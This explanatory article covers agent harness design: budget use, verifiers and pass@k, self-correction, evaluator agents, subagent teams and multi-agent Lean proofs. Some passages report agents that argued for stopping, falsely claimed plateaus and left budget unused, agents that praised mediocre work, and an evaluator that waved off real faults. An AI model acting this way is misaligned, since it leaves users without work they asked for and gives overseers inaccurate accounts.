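*Inverse Rubric Optimization*, from Fulcrum, a research group that studies long-running agents, introduced a task in which an agent must learn the preferences of a hidden judge. In a follow-up study in June 2026, Fulcrum used the task to test what makes an agent keep working. The judge is Claude Opus 4.6, and it scores poems by the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent, normally another copy of Opus 4.6, writes the prompt for Haiku, decides how many poems to have scored, studies the results and revises the prompt. Each score uses one label from a fixed budget. At the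 end, the judge rates poems from the last prompt the agent submitted.

Fulcrum splits performance into efficiency, which is how much the agent improves per label, and propensity, which is how much of the budget it uses before it stops. If each label adds about e to the score and the agent uses u labels, the total gain is roughly e × u, although e usually shrinks as the easy improvements run out. An agent with a high e and a low u will look weak because it stops early, and a bigger budget may not help it much. In Fulcrum's first experiments, agents with larger budgets used more labels but a smaller share of their budget.

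The follow-up tried four changes to the harness. In the "work harder" version, the harness saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving it. In the gated version, it told the agent that the final evaluation would unlock only after it had used 95% of its labels. The handoff version ended the agent's session when it submitted and started a fresh agent in the same workspace, with the saved prompt, a summary written by the previous agent and all the evaluation files. The last version compacted the context every 40,000 tokens and kept roughly the last 5,000 in full.

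With a budget of 10,000 labels, handoff and compaction produced the highest scores. Agents mostly responded to the "work harder" messages by arguing for stopping. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, then kept replying without using labels, and on average more than half the budget was left. The gate made agents use nearly all of their budget, but much of it went to large batches of poems from prompts they had already tested.

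Handoff and compaction also raised scores with 1,000 labels, where agents already used most of the budget. For this test, Fulcrum ran five agents in succession with 200 labels each. Both methods used about 2.4 times as many tokens as a run with the same prompt and no resets. The improvement per label went up, but the improvement per token stayed about the same, so the agents seem to have gained mainly by thinking longer about each result. An agent can therefore appear more efficient with one resource because it has a higher propensity to use another.

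Prompts also had a large effect. In one test, the agent was told in a short note that the task was learnable, that some prompt would score around 9, and that a score of 4 was far from the best possible. With 1,000 labels, this note alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on Fulcrum's normalised scale. A long instruction to try really hard, with no details about the task, didn't help. Combining handoff with the learnability note and some advice on strategy roughly doubled Opus 4.6's scores at every budget. However, the note includes the fact that a good solution exists, which an evaluator who designed the task can supply but a user with an unsolved problem may not know.

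Fulcrum found, as Xia and colleagues did, that telling an agent to continue did little, while shortening its record of earlier attempts kept it working. Neither study shows whether the failed attempts in that record cause agents to stop early, because a reset removes them and shortens the context at the same time.

The Fulcrum study covers only one family of artificial tasks, with five hidden judges, and its evidence for handoff comes from Opus 4.6 alone. That evidence also seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that resets were unnecessary for the older Opus 4.5. The tasks may explain the difference. Anthropic's agents had a written specification to compare their work against, whereas Fulcrum's agents had no way to check whether a better prompt existed.

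## When does checking its own work make a model perform better?

A harness can have a model attempt the same task several times, but the extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

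pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts will produce at least one right answer in ten independent attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). This measure, called pass@10, comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). Some researchers read it as an estimate of latent ability. But a user usually needs one answer, so pass@10 reflects what the user gets only if someone picks the right answer out of the ten.

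Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a verifier that makes mistakes. Let τ be the share of right answers it accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Each attempt is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the harness submits the first accepted answer, that answer is right with probability a/s. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^N, so

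success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.18 and s is 0.26. Ten attempts succeed about 66% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise that above a/s, or 69%. Other verifiers give quite different results for the same model:

| Verifier (p = 0.2) | Ten attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 89% | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 1% of wrong answers | 84% | 96% |
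| Accepts 100% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 69% | 71% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 66% | 69% |
| Accepts 50% of each (no better than chance) | 20% | 20% |

Accepting fewer wrong answers helps much more than rejecting fewer right ones, because the model can try again after a right answer is rejected. The same verifier is also less useful on harder tasks, because more of the answers it checks are wrong. If p, the chance that an attempt is right, falls to 0.02, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones limits accuracy to 16%, however many times the model retries.

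### Correlated attempts and correlated mistakes

Applying the pass@k formula to a model's average success rate gives too high a figure if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average success rate is 20%, so the formula gives 89% for ten attempts per task, but those attempts would solve only about half of the tasks. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula is only an upper bound whenever attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

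Treating repeated attempts as independent can greatly overestimate how many problems a model will solve. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems. They actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in attempts from Google's Gemma-7B adds only 1.6 percentage points, because the two models mostly get stuck on the same problems. If they failed independently, the gain would be about five points.

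Verifiers can also make the same mistakes as each other. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and left final success almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single call, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

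A harness can avoid judges by submitting the most common answer. But more attempts only make that answer more likely to win, even if it is wrong. On MATH, voting leaves Llama-3-8B-Instruct near 43% while pass@k eventually reaches 98%. Selection by a trained verifier can also stop improving as attempts increase. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 16 attempts on hard geometry problems raised pass@k from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 38%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the "generation-verification gap" as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. By that definition, the extra attempts widened the gap from 22 to 31 points.

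An imperfect verifier can lower the score when a model gets only one attempt. Iyengar found that a coding agent solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified problems on a single attempt, but only 25.1% after a judge model had filtered its patches. The judge rejected some correct patches, and the agent had no others to submit in their place.

### Outside feedback

The most useful checks provide information that the model didn't have when it wrote its answer. A compiler can report that a program calls a function that doesn't exist, and a test can show that the program returns the wrong number. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a proof checker as an "oracle verifier" because it accepts a formal proof only if the proof is valid. Since such a checker never accepts an invalid proof, the success rate keeps rising with more attempts for as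 long as some attempt can still succeed.

Tests are a weaker check because they cover only some of the ways a program can be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests to select programs and a much larger test suite to find out which were really correct. Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. When the researchers subtracted points for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation cost nothing. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be harder, and a program that passes on a harder task is more likely to be wrong.

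A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but those it does write are harder to catch. Iyengar reports that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed HumanEval's tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. A test suite that was good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for a stronger one.

Models can also write their own tests. Running them gives real feedback, but a model that misunderstood the task may repeat the same mistake in both the code and the tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies this by having models write tests under a false premise. On one benchmark, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the tests led to the wrong choice among 64 programs. On another, the increase reduced that rate by at most about three percentage points.

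A verifier can judge an agent's run by reading the record of it or by inspecting what the agent produced. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) compared the two approaches using five recorded runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The highest possible score was 86, because no run had passed on the other three tasks. The same judge model, gpt-5.6-luna, was credited with 74 tasks when it scored the transcripts and 80 when a harness had it check the finished environment. In the second case, it first worked out the requirements from the task description, without seeing the agent's account of its work, and then ran the checks. These also exposed some faulty solutions that the benchmark's own grader had passed.

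The advantage may be smaller than six tasks. A different judge model that also read transcripts reportedly reached about 78. Sun and colleagues also give credit if any of the runs tied for first place passed. This favors their own method, which can easily produce ties because it sorts runs mainly into five grades, while the transcript judge gives finer scores.

### Rereading an answer without help

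A model can also reread its answer with no new information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Early papers reported that this worked well. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of those gains to harnesses that compared each response with the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. The model therefore never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

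Huang and colleagues asked each model to answer, criticize its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. They tested this with and without the answer key on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, unaided | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
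| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models could often produce a better answer, but they couldn't reliably identify when their first one needed replacing. Debate between copies of a model gave better results than a single answer, but worse results than simple voting with the same number of responses. When each method used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%.

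Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why strong models have more to lose. If A is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

A model that starts at 95% accuracy has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so revision helps only if it repairs wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K. Revision repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, for a gain of 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% would lose about eight points. Llama's starting score is surprisingly low for this model, so the second pass may have helped mostly by giving it another chance to work through the problem.

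Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Revision hurt accuracy most on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where 20 of 28 models got worse. A separate test on BoolQ compared five wordings of the revision request. All five lowered average accuracy, and pushing the model harder to change its answer mostly made it change more correct answers to wrong ones. The experimental procedures differed between models, so these counts only roughly indicate how common the problem is.

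Self-correction works better when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy a formula. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Across all five models, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of problems.

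On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model corrected 10.6% of all its answers but spoiled 9.3%, so it lost more than a quarter of those it had originally got right. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether using the same computation for extra attempts and a vote among them would have worked better.

So the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule, though rereading is still unreliable when the model can't easily check the answer. These experiments may also not show the full change, because newer models often correct themselves while reasoning, before their first answer.

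### Verify and refine on Olympiad problems

Written mathematical proofs fall somewhere between these cases. There is no program to run, but a reader can check each step separately. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used this on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The same model acts as both solver and verifier, with no code, web search or other tools:

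1. The solver writes a proof, with instructions to be rigorous and to admit if the solution is incomplete.
2. The solver reviews and improves its work. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens in the first step, so this step also gives it more room to think.
3. The verifier checks the proof line by line and writes a bug report, without trying to fix anything. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
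4. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the report.
5. The solver revises the proof using the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure until it produced a solution or they gave up. For comparison, they cite tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best one for human graders:

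| Model | Best of 32, chosen by the model | Verify-and-refine pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The formula for imperfect verifiers suggests why requiring five passes might help. If the verifier in the earlier example made independent mistakes each time, a right answer would pass all five checks 59% of the time and a wrong one only once in 100,000. Ten attempts would then succeed about 72% of the time and thirty attempts 98%, compared with a ceiling of 69% with a single check. Real checks by the same model aren't independent, as the judges on MATH-500 showed, so the benefit is probably much smaller. Huang and Yang say their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they didn't measure how often it did.

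The comparison also doesn't control for compute. The paper doesn't state how many runs each solution took, and it counts a problem as solved if the procedure eventually produced a correct proof. In the initial experiments, Gemini received hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. It later solved both without hints, but used more compute. None of the models solved Problem 6.

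A later outside test is more convincing. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The agent scored 94.5%, while the model alone scored 57.7%. Again, the test doesn't separate the effect of the checking from that of the additional computation.

### A separate evaluator for software

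An application built from a one-sentence request has no answer key and usually no tests. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In March 2026 it described a harness that divides the job among three agents:

- The **planner** expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would carry through to everything built on it.
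- The **generator** builds the application, originally one feature at a time.
- The **evaluator** opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would and checks the database. If the work falls below a set threshold on any criterion, the generator gets a list of faults to fix.

Before work began on each feature, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for one part of a game-making program had 27 test criteria.

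Anthropic tried the harness on that program with Claude Opus 4.5, and gave the same request to a single agent. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. In the full harness's version they did, and it had many more features, but it cost over 20 times as much. This was one informal comparison, judged by the harness's designer. The harness also combined planning with checking, and Anthropic didn't test what the single agent could have done with 20 times the budget.

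Separating the evaluator from the generator didn't by itself make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found real faults but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The designer read its logs, looked for judgments that differed from their own, and rewrote the prompt. This took several rounds before the evaluator's grading seemed reasonable, but Anthropic found it much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator continued to miss subtle bugs, especially in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

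With Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluation to the end of the build. Many tasks no longer needed it, but it still helped on work near the limit of what the model could do alone. In the music-production program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. It couldn't judge how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

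### LangChain's gain on Terminal-Bench

Trivedy (2026) reports in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* that the score of LangChain's coding agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. LangChain sells software for building and monitoring agents, and the article promotes its products.

The agent's most common failure was to write a solution, reread the code, decide it looked fine and stop. LangChain changed the prompt to tell the agent to plan how it would check its work, write tests if there were none, run them and compare the results with the original request. The harness also intercepted the agent when it tried to finish and reminded it to check the work against the task description. These changes led the agent to rely less on rereading and more on outside feedback from tests, though it still had to write good ones.

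LangChain also changed several other things. The harness gave the agent a map of its folders and a list of available software, warned it when time was running short, and suggested a new approach after repeated edits to the same file. It varied how much the model reasoned, using the highest setting for planning and final checks and a lower one in between. The reasoning setting alone could make a large difference to the score. With the highest setting throughout, the agent scored 53.9% because it often ran out of time, compared with 63.6% with the next one down.

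Trivedy doesn't report a separate score for each change, so the effect of self-checking is unknown. Measuring that effect would require varying the parts independently, as a later factorial experiment did with three harnesses. The full gain is about 12 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. LangChain also found the agent's weaknesses by studying its failures on the same benchmark and reports no test on held-out tasks, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the harness. Trivedy attributes that score to LangChain not having repeated the tuning process for Claude.

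## What do subagents add, and when do they get in the way?

In Anthropic's software-building harness, the planner, generator and evaluator had fixed jobs. More often, a main agent decides during a run which parts of the work to hand to subagents. It calls a subagent the same way it calls any other tool.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how subagents work in Claude's Research feature. The lead agent makes a plan for answering the user's question and saves it outside its context, because the harness truncates anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then writes a brief for each subagent, and the harness typically starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches repeatedly, judges the results, and returns only its findings, so the pages it read stay out of the lead agent's context. The lead agent waits for the whole batch to finish, then either starts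 more subagents or writes the answer. A separate agent adds the citations.

Anthropic found that the lead agent's brief to a subagent needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. In early versions, the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Some early versions also started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic now tells the lead agent to use one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

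### Gains, costs and the control they require

A team of agents can search in parallel, which saves time and may make the search broader. Each subagent starts with a clean context, so it avoids some of the decline in performance that affects long runs. It can also check an answer more independently if it hasn't seen how the main agent reached it. The harness can give subagents different roles, tools or models. A team also usually does more total computation than a single agent.

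Subagents cause problems mostly because information is split between them and the main agent. The main agent has to condense what it knows into a brief, and the subagent has to condense what it found into a reply. Either summary may leave out something important. Subagents can also duplicate each other's work or make conflicting edits, and the messages and repeated reading use extra tokens.

Extra computation doesn't require subagents, so a fair test has to separate its effect from the others. Let S(b) be a single agent's score with a budget of b tokens, and M(b) the team's score with the same total. If the single agent used b₁ tokens and the team used b₂, the measured gain is

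M(b₂) − S(b₁) = [M(b₂) − S(b₂)] + [S(b₂) − S(b₁)]

The effect of dividing the work is M(b₂) − S(b₂), and the rest of the gain is what a single agent would have gained from a bigger budget. Measuring S(b₂) means giving one agent as many tokens as the whole team. The agent must also be able to use them, but Fulcrum's agents often stopped with much of their budget left, and a long run can fill the context window. A fair control therefore needs compaction or handoffs, or several independent attempts with a way to choose between them.

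### Anthropic's research system

A team of a Claude Opus 4 lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the task and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

The multi-agent system probably used far more tokens than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. If those averages apply here, the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic says such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance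 in performance.

This correlation doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the team's token budget. If its score had already levelled off because its context was full, dividing the work made the extra tokens useful, but a longer run might have achieved much of the same gain if the score was still rising.

Newer models also score higher on BrowseComp with multiple agents than alone. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% alone and 88.5% with multiple agents, and Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% and 93.3%. Mythos 5's failure rate therefore fell by 44%, from 12.0% to 6.7%. The figures come from Anthropic's system card, and R&D World's table doesn't list token budgets.

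### Which tasks benefit from a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of coordination. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested up to nine models on six benchmarks with the same prompts and tools. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent** agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
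- **Centralized** teams have a lead agent that directs subagents over several rounds.
- **Decentralized** teams debate as equals until they agree.
- **Hybrid** teams have a lead agent but also let the others talk to each other.

The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with two kinds of team:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
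| Finance Agent (analyst work) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Decentralized teams did better than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and WorkBench (+5.6%). Averaged over everything, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

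The finance questions are easy to divide among subagents. One can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory (which every agent could already see) and a third to the crafting, although only the third job was necessary.

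Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, so each agent in a team got fewer turns. That could put teams at a disadvantage on long sequential tasks. Although they describe this as matching computation, it doesn't guarantee equal token use. The paper reports overheads from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid ones, and in one place describes these as 1.6 to 6.2 times the tokens of a single agent. If teams did use that many more tokens, some of their gain on finance tasks may come from extra computation, while their losses on PlanCraft happened despite it.

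The coding results are also imprecise. Each of eight models attempted only 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the centralized team's deficit is about three successes out of 160 attempts. The independent team isn't a good test of repeated attempts either, because it has no step for selecting the best answer.

The paper's best-known finding is that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent scores above about 45%. This comes from a regression across all 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. With every variable standardized, the effect of adding agents (measured on a logarithmic scale) is

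0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exact, that would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the mean to 0.7 above it.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a later version of the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, calls the threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. I'd use it as a reason to try a single agent first, but a task's structure seems at least as important. PlanCraft and WorkBench are both above the threshold, yet teams did much worse than a single agent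 on PlanCraft and about as well as one on WorkBench.

### The case against parallel writers

The best-known argument against teams of agents comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two subagents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its brief and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. The main agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit together.

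Giving both subagents the original request would help, but their tasks may also depend on earlier conversation and on what the main agent learned from its tools. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of the work. Even the full record isn't enough if the subagents work at the same time, because each makes decisions that the other can't see. The bird and the background could both match the request but differ in visual style. Yan's default was a single agent that makes every change in sequence, with a separate model to compress the history on very long jobs.

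Anthropic published its account of the research system a day after Yan's article, and the two seemed to contradict each other. *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (Kellogg, 2025) replied that they didn't really conflict, since Yan's compression model was already a second agent. Anthropic said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Two subagents that read the same web page waste some tokens, but if they edit the same function, one may break the other's work. Yan noted that Claude Code's subagents, at that time, usually only answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent.

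An experiment at Anthropic is a better counterexample, because many agents wrote code at once. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the experiment to teach how to divide such work. If every agent is told to "fix the compiler", they may all find the same bug and invalidate each other's edits, so the slides recommend giving each agent a separate failure, component or set of test cases.

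In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) accepts that agents have improved but still objects to parallel writers. Yan argues that the impressive demonstrations had a simple success criterion that a program could check, which most real software lacks. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, had a swarm build a web browser. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls the result a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

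Cognition found extra agents useful when only one of them writes code. Its review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that its coding agent, Devin, proposes, about 58% of them severe. This works best when the reviewer hasn't seen Devin's context and has to work out what the code does from the code itself. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which of the reported bugs to act on. Yan doesn't compare this with using the same number of tokens for a longer check by Devin itself, and Cognition sells the product.

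Cognition also let a cheaper model ask a stronger one for help. Its SWE-1.5 model was too weak to recognize when it needed help or work out what to ask, but the same setup worked well between Claude and GPT models. In a third design, a manager agent splits a large task among child agents. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and wrongly assumed that the child agents had the same information they did. The child agents also didn't pass on discoveries that the others needed unless Cognition specifically worked on that.

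### How much information gets lost?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured this kind of loss more directly. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while the facts that favored the right one were divided among them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of trials, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%.

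The single agent's results show these models could solve the problem, so the groups failed because they didn't share or use the information properly. The loss is probably smaller in ordinary work, since the test's designers deliberately made the shared facts misleading. A lead agent that writes good briefs and reads every reply might also do better than four equal agents that vote.

The same study tested swarms of up to 80 agents that wrote code for a fantasy game over 12 hours. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. All the games were bad,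 and telling the agents to follow a hierarchy or take assigned roles made little difference.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices, which limits the range of options they explore in parallel. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop" for their code. This is much the same problem as the correlated attempts discussed earlier.

Coordination looked more promising in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A swarm of 45 Mythos Preview agents, which shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But the independent agents had instructions to search only the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's findings were elsewhere. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable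 per token within the core code, so the swarm's freedom to look in easier places may explain much of its advantage. The two methods had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so together they found more than either did alone.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Formal mathematical proofs avoid several of these problems. Lean, a programming language for proofs, checks every step. Once it accepts a proof, any agent can use the theorem without reading the proof. Agents still have to agree on which theorems to prove and state them correctly, but they don't have to trust each other's reasoning.

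Dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September. By the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The agents followed a simplified version of the first proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995.

Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that developed the platform of the same name. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, which keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent could split a difficult statement into parts, and others could look up which unproved parts were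 ready to work on. The platform stored statements and proofs in separate files, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same files. It also kept a plain-language description of each theorem, which helped agents find and reuse existing results.

The agents also checked each other's work in ways that Lean couldn't. Lean can verify a proof, but it doesn't stop an agent from wasting days trying to prove a false statement. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's claim about modular functions, and the second agent abandoned its planned proof. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma another had expected to take days would need a major theorem that the project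 had estimated would take months.

People occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with far more agents and a simpler harness. One lead agent split up the problem for 999 helpers. Each agent had a shell, a file editor, Lean and its mathematics library, and its own branch of the code. Submitted proofs went to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. Instead of Prove2Me, the agents used an ordinary Postgres database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. No researcher directed them, though the harness sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left and encouraged it to continue.

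When agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine.

| | Published in September | Published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
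| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional human direction | Git, a shared database and a lead agent |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second team also had a considerable head start. It received 47 proved lemmas from the first project, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. Much of the difficulty in the first run was deciding what to prove and in what order, and Prove2Me had helped with this. So the second run shows that Fable 5.2 agents could coordinate through general tools once they had this outline, but not that they could have managed without it.

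The runs differed in model, number of agents, harness and starting material, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. The failed attempts before Prove2Me are better evidence that coordination mattered, although Anthropic describes them only briefly. Its September announcement doesn't report an attempt by a single agent.

The large team's advantage in speed is easier to establish. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in 28,700 agent-hours, which would take one agent over three years at the same pace. A single agent might use fewer tokens because it wouldn't have to coordinate with others, but it would have to keep track of the project through thousands of compactions or handoffs. A matched-budget test would show whether it could, but would probably take too long to run.

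## How much does the harness change scores when the model is held fixed?

Published estimates of the harness's effect range from zero to almost 50 percentage points. Mature harnesses with generous limits usually score within a few points of each other, while the largest gaps tend to involve a harness that is poorly suited to the model or task, or barely works with it. Many of the studies ran each combination of model and harness only once, so it helps to know first how much scores vary between identical runs.

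### How much a score changes by itself

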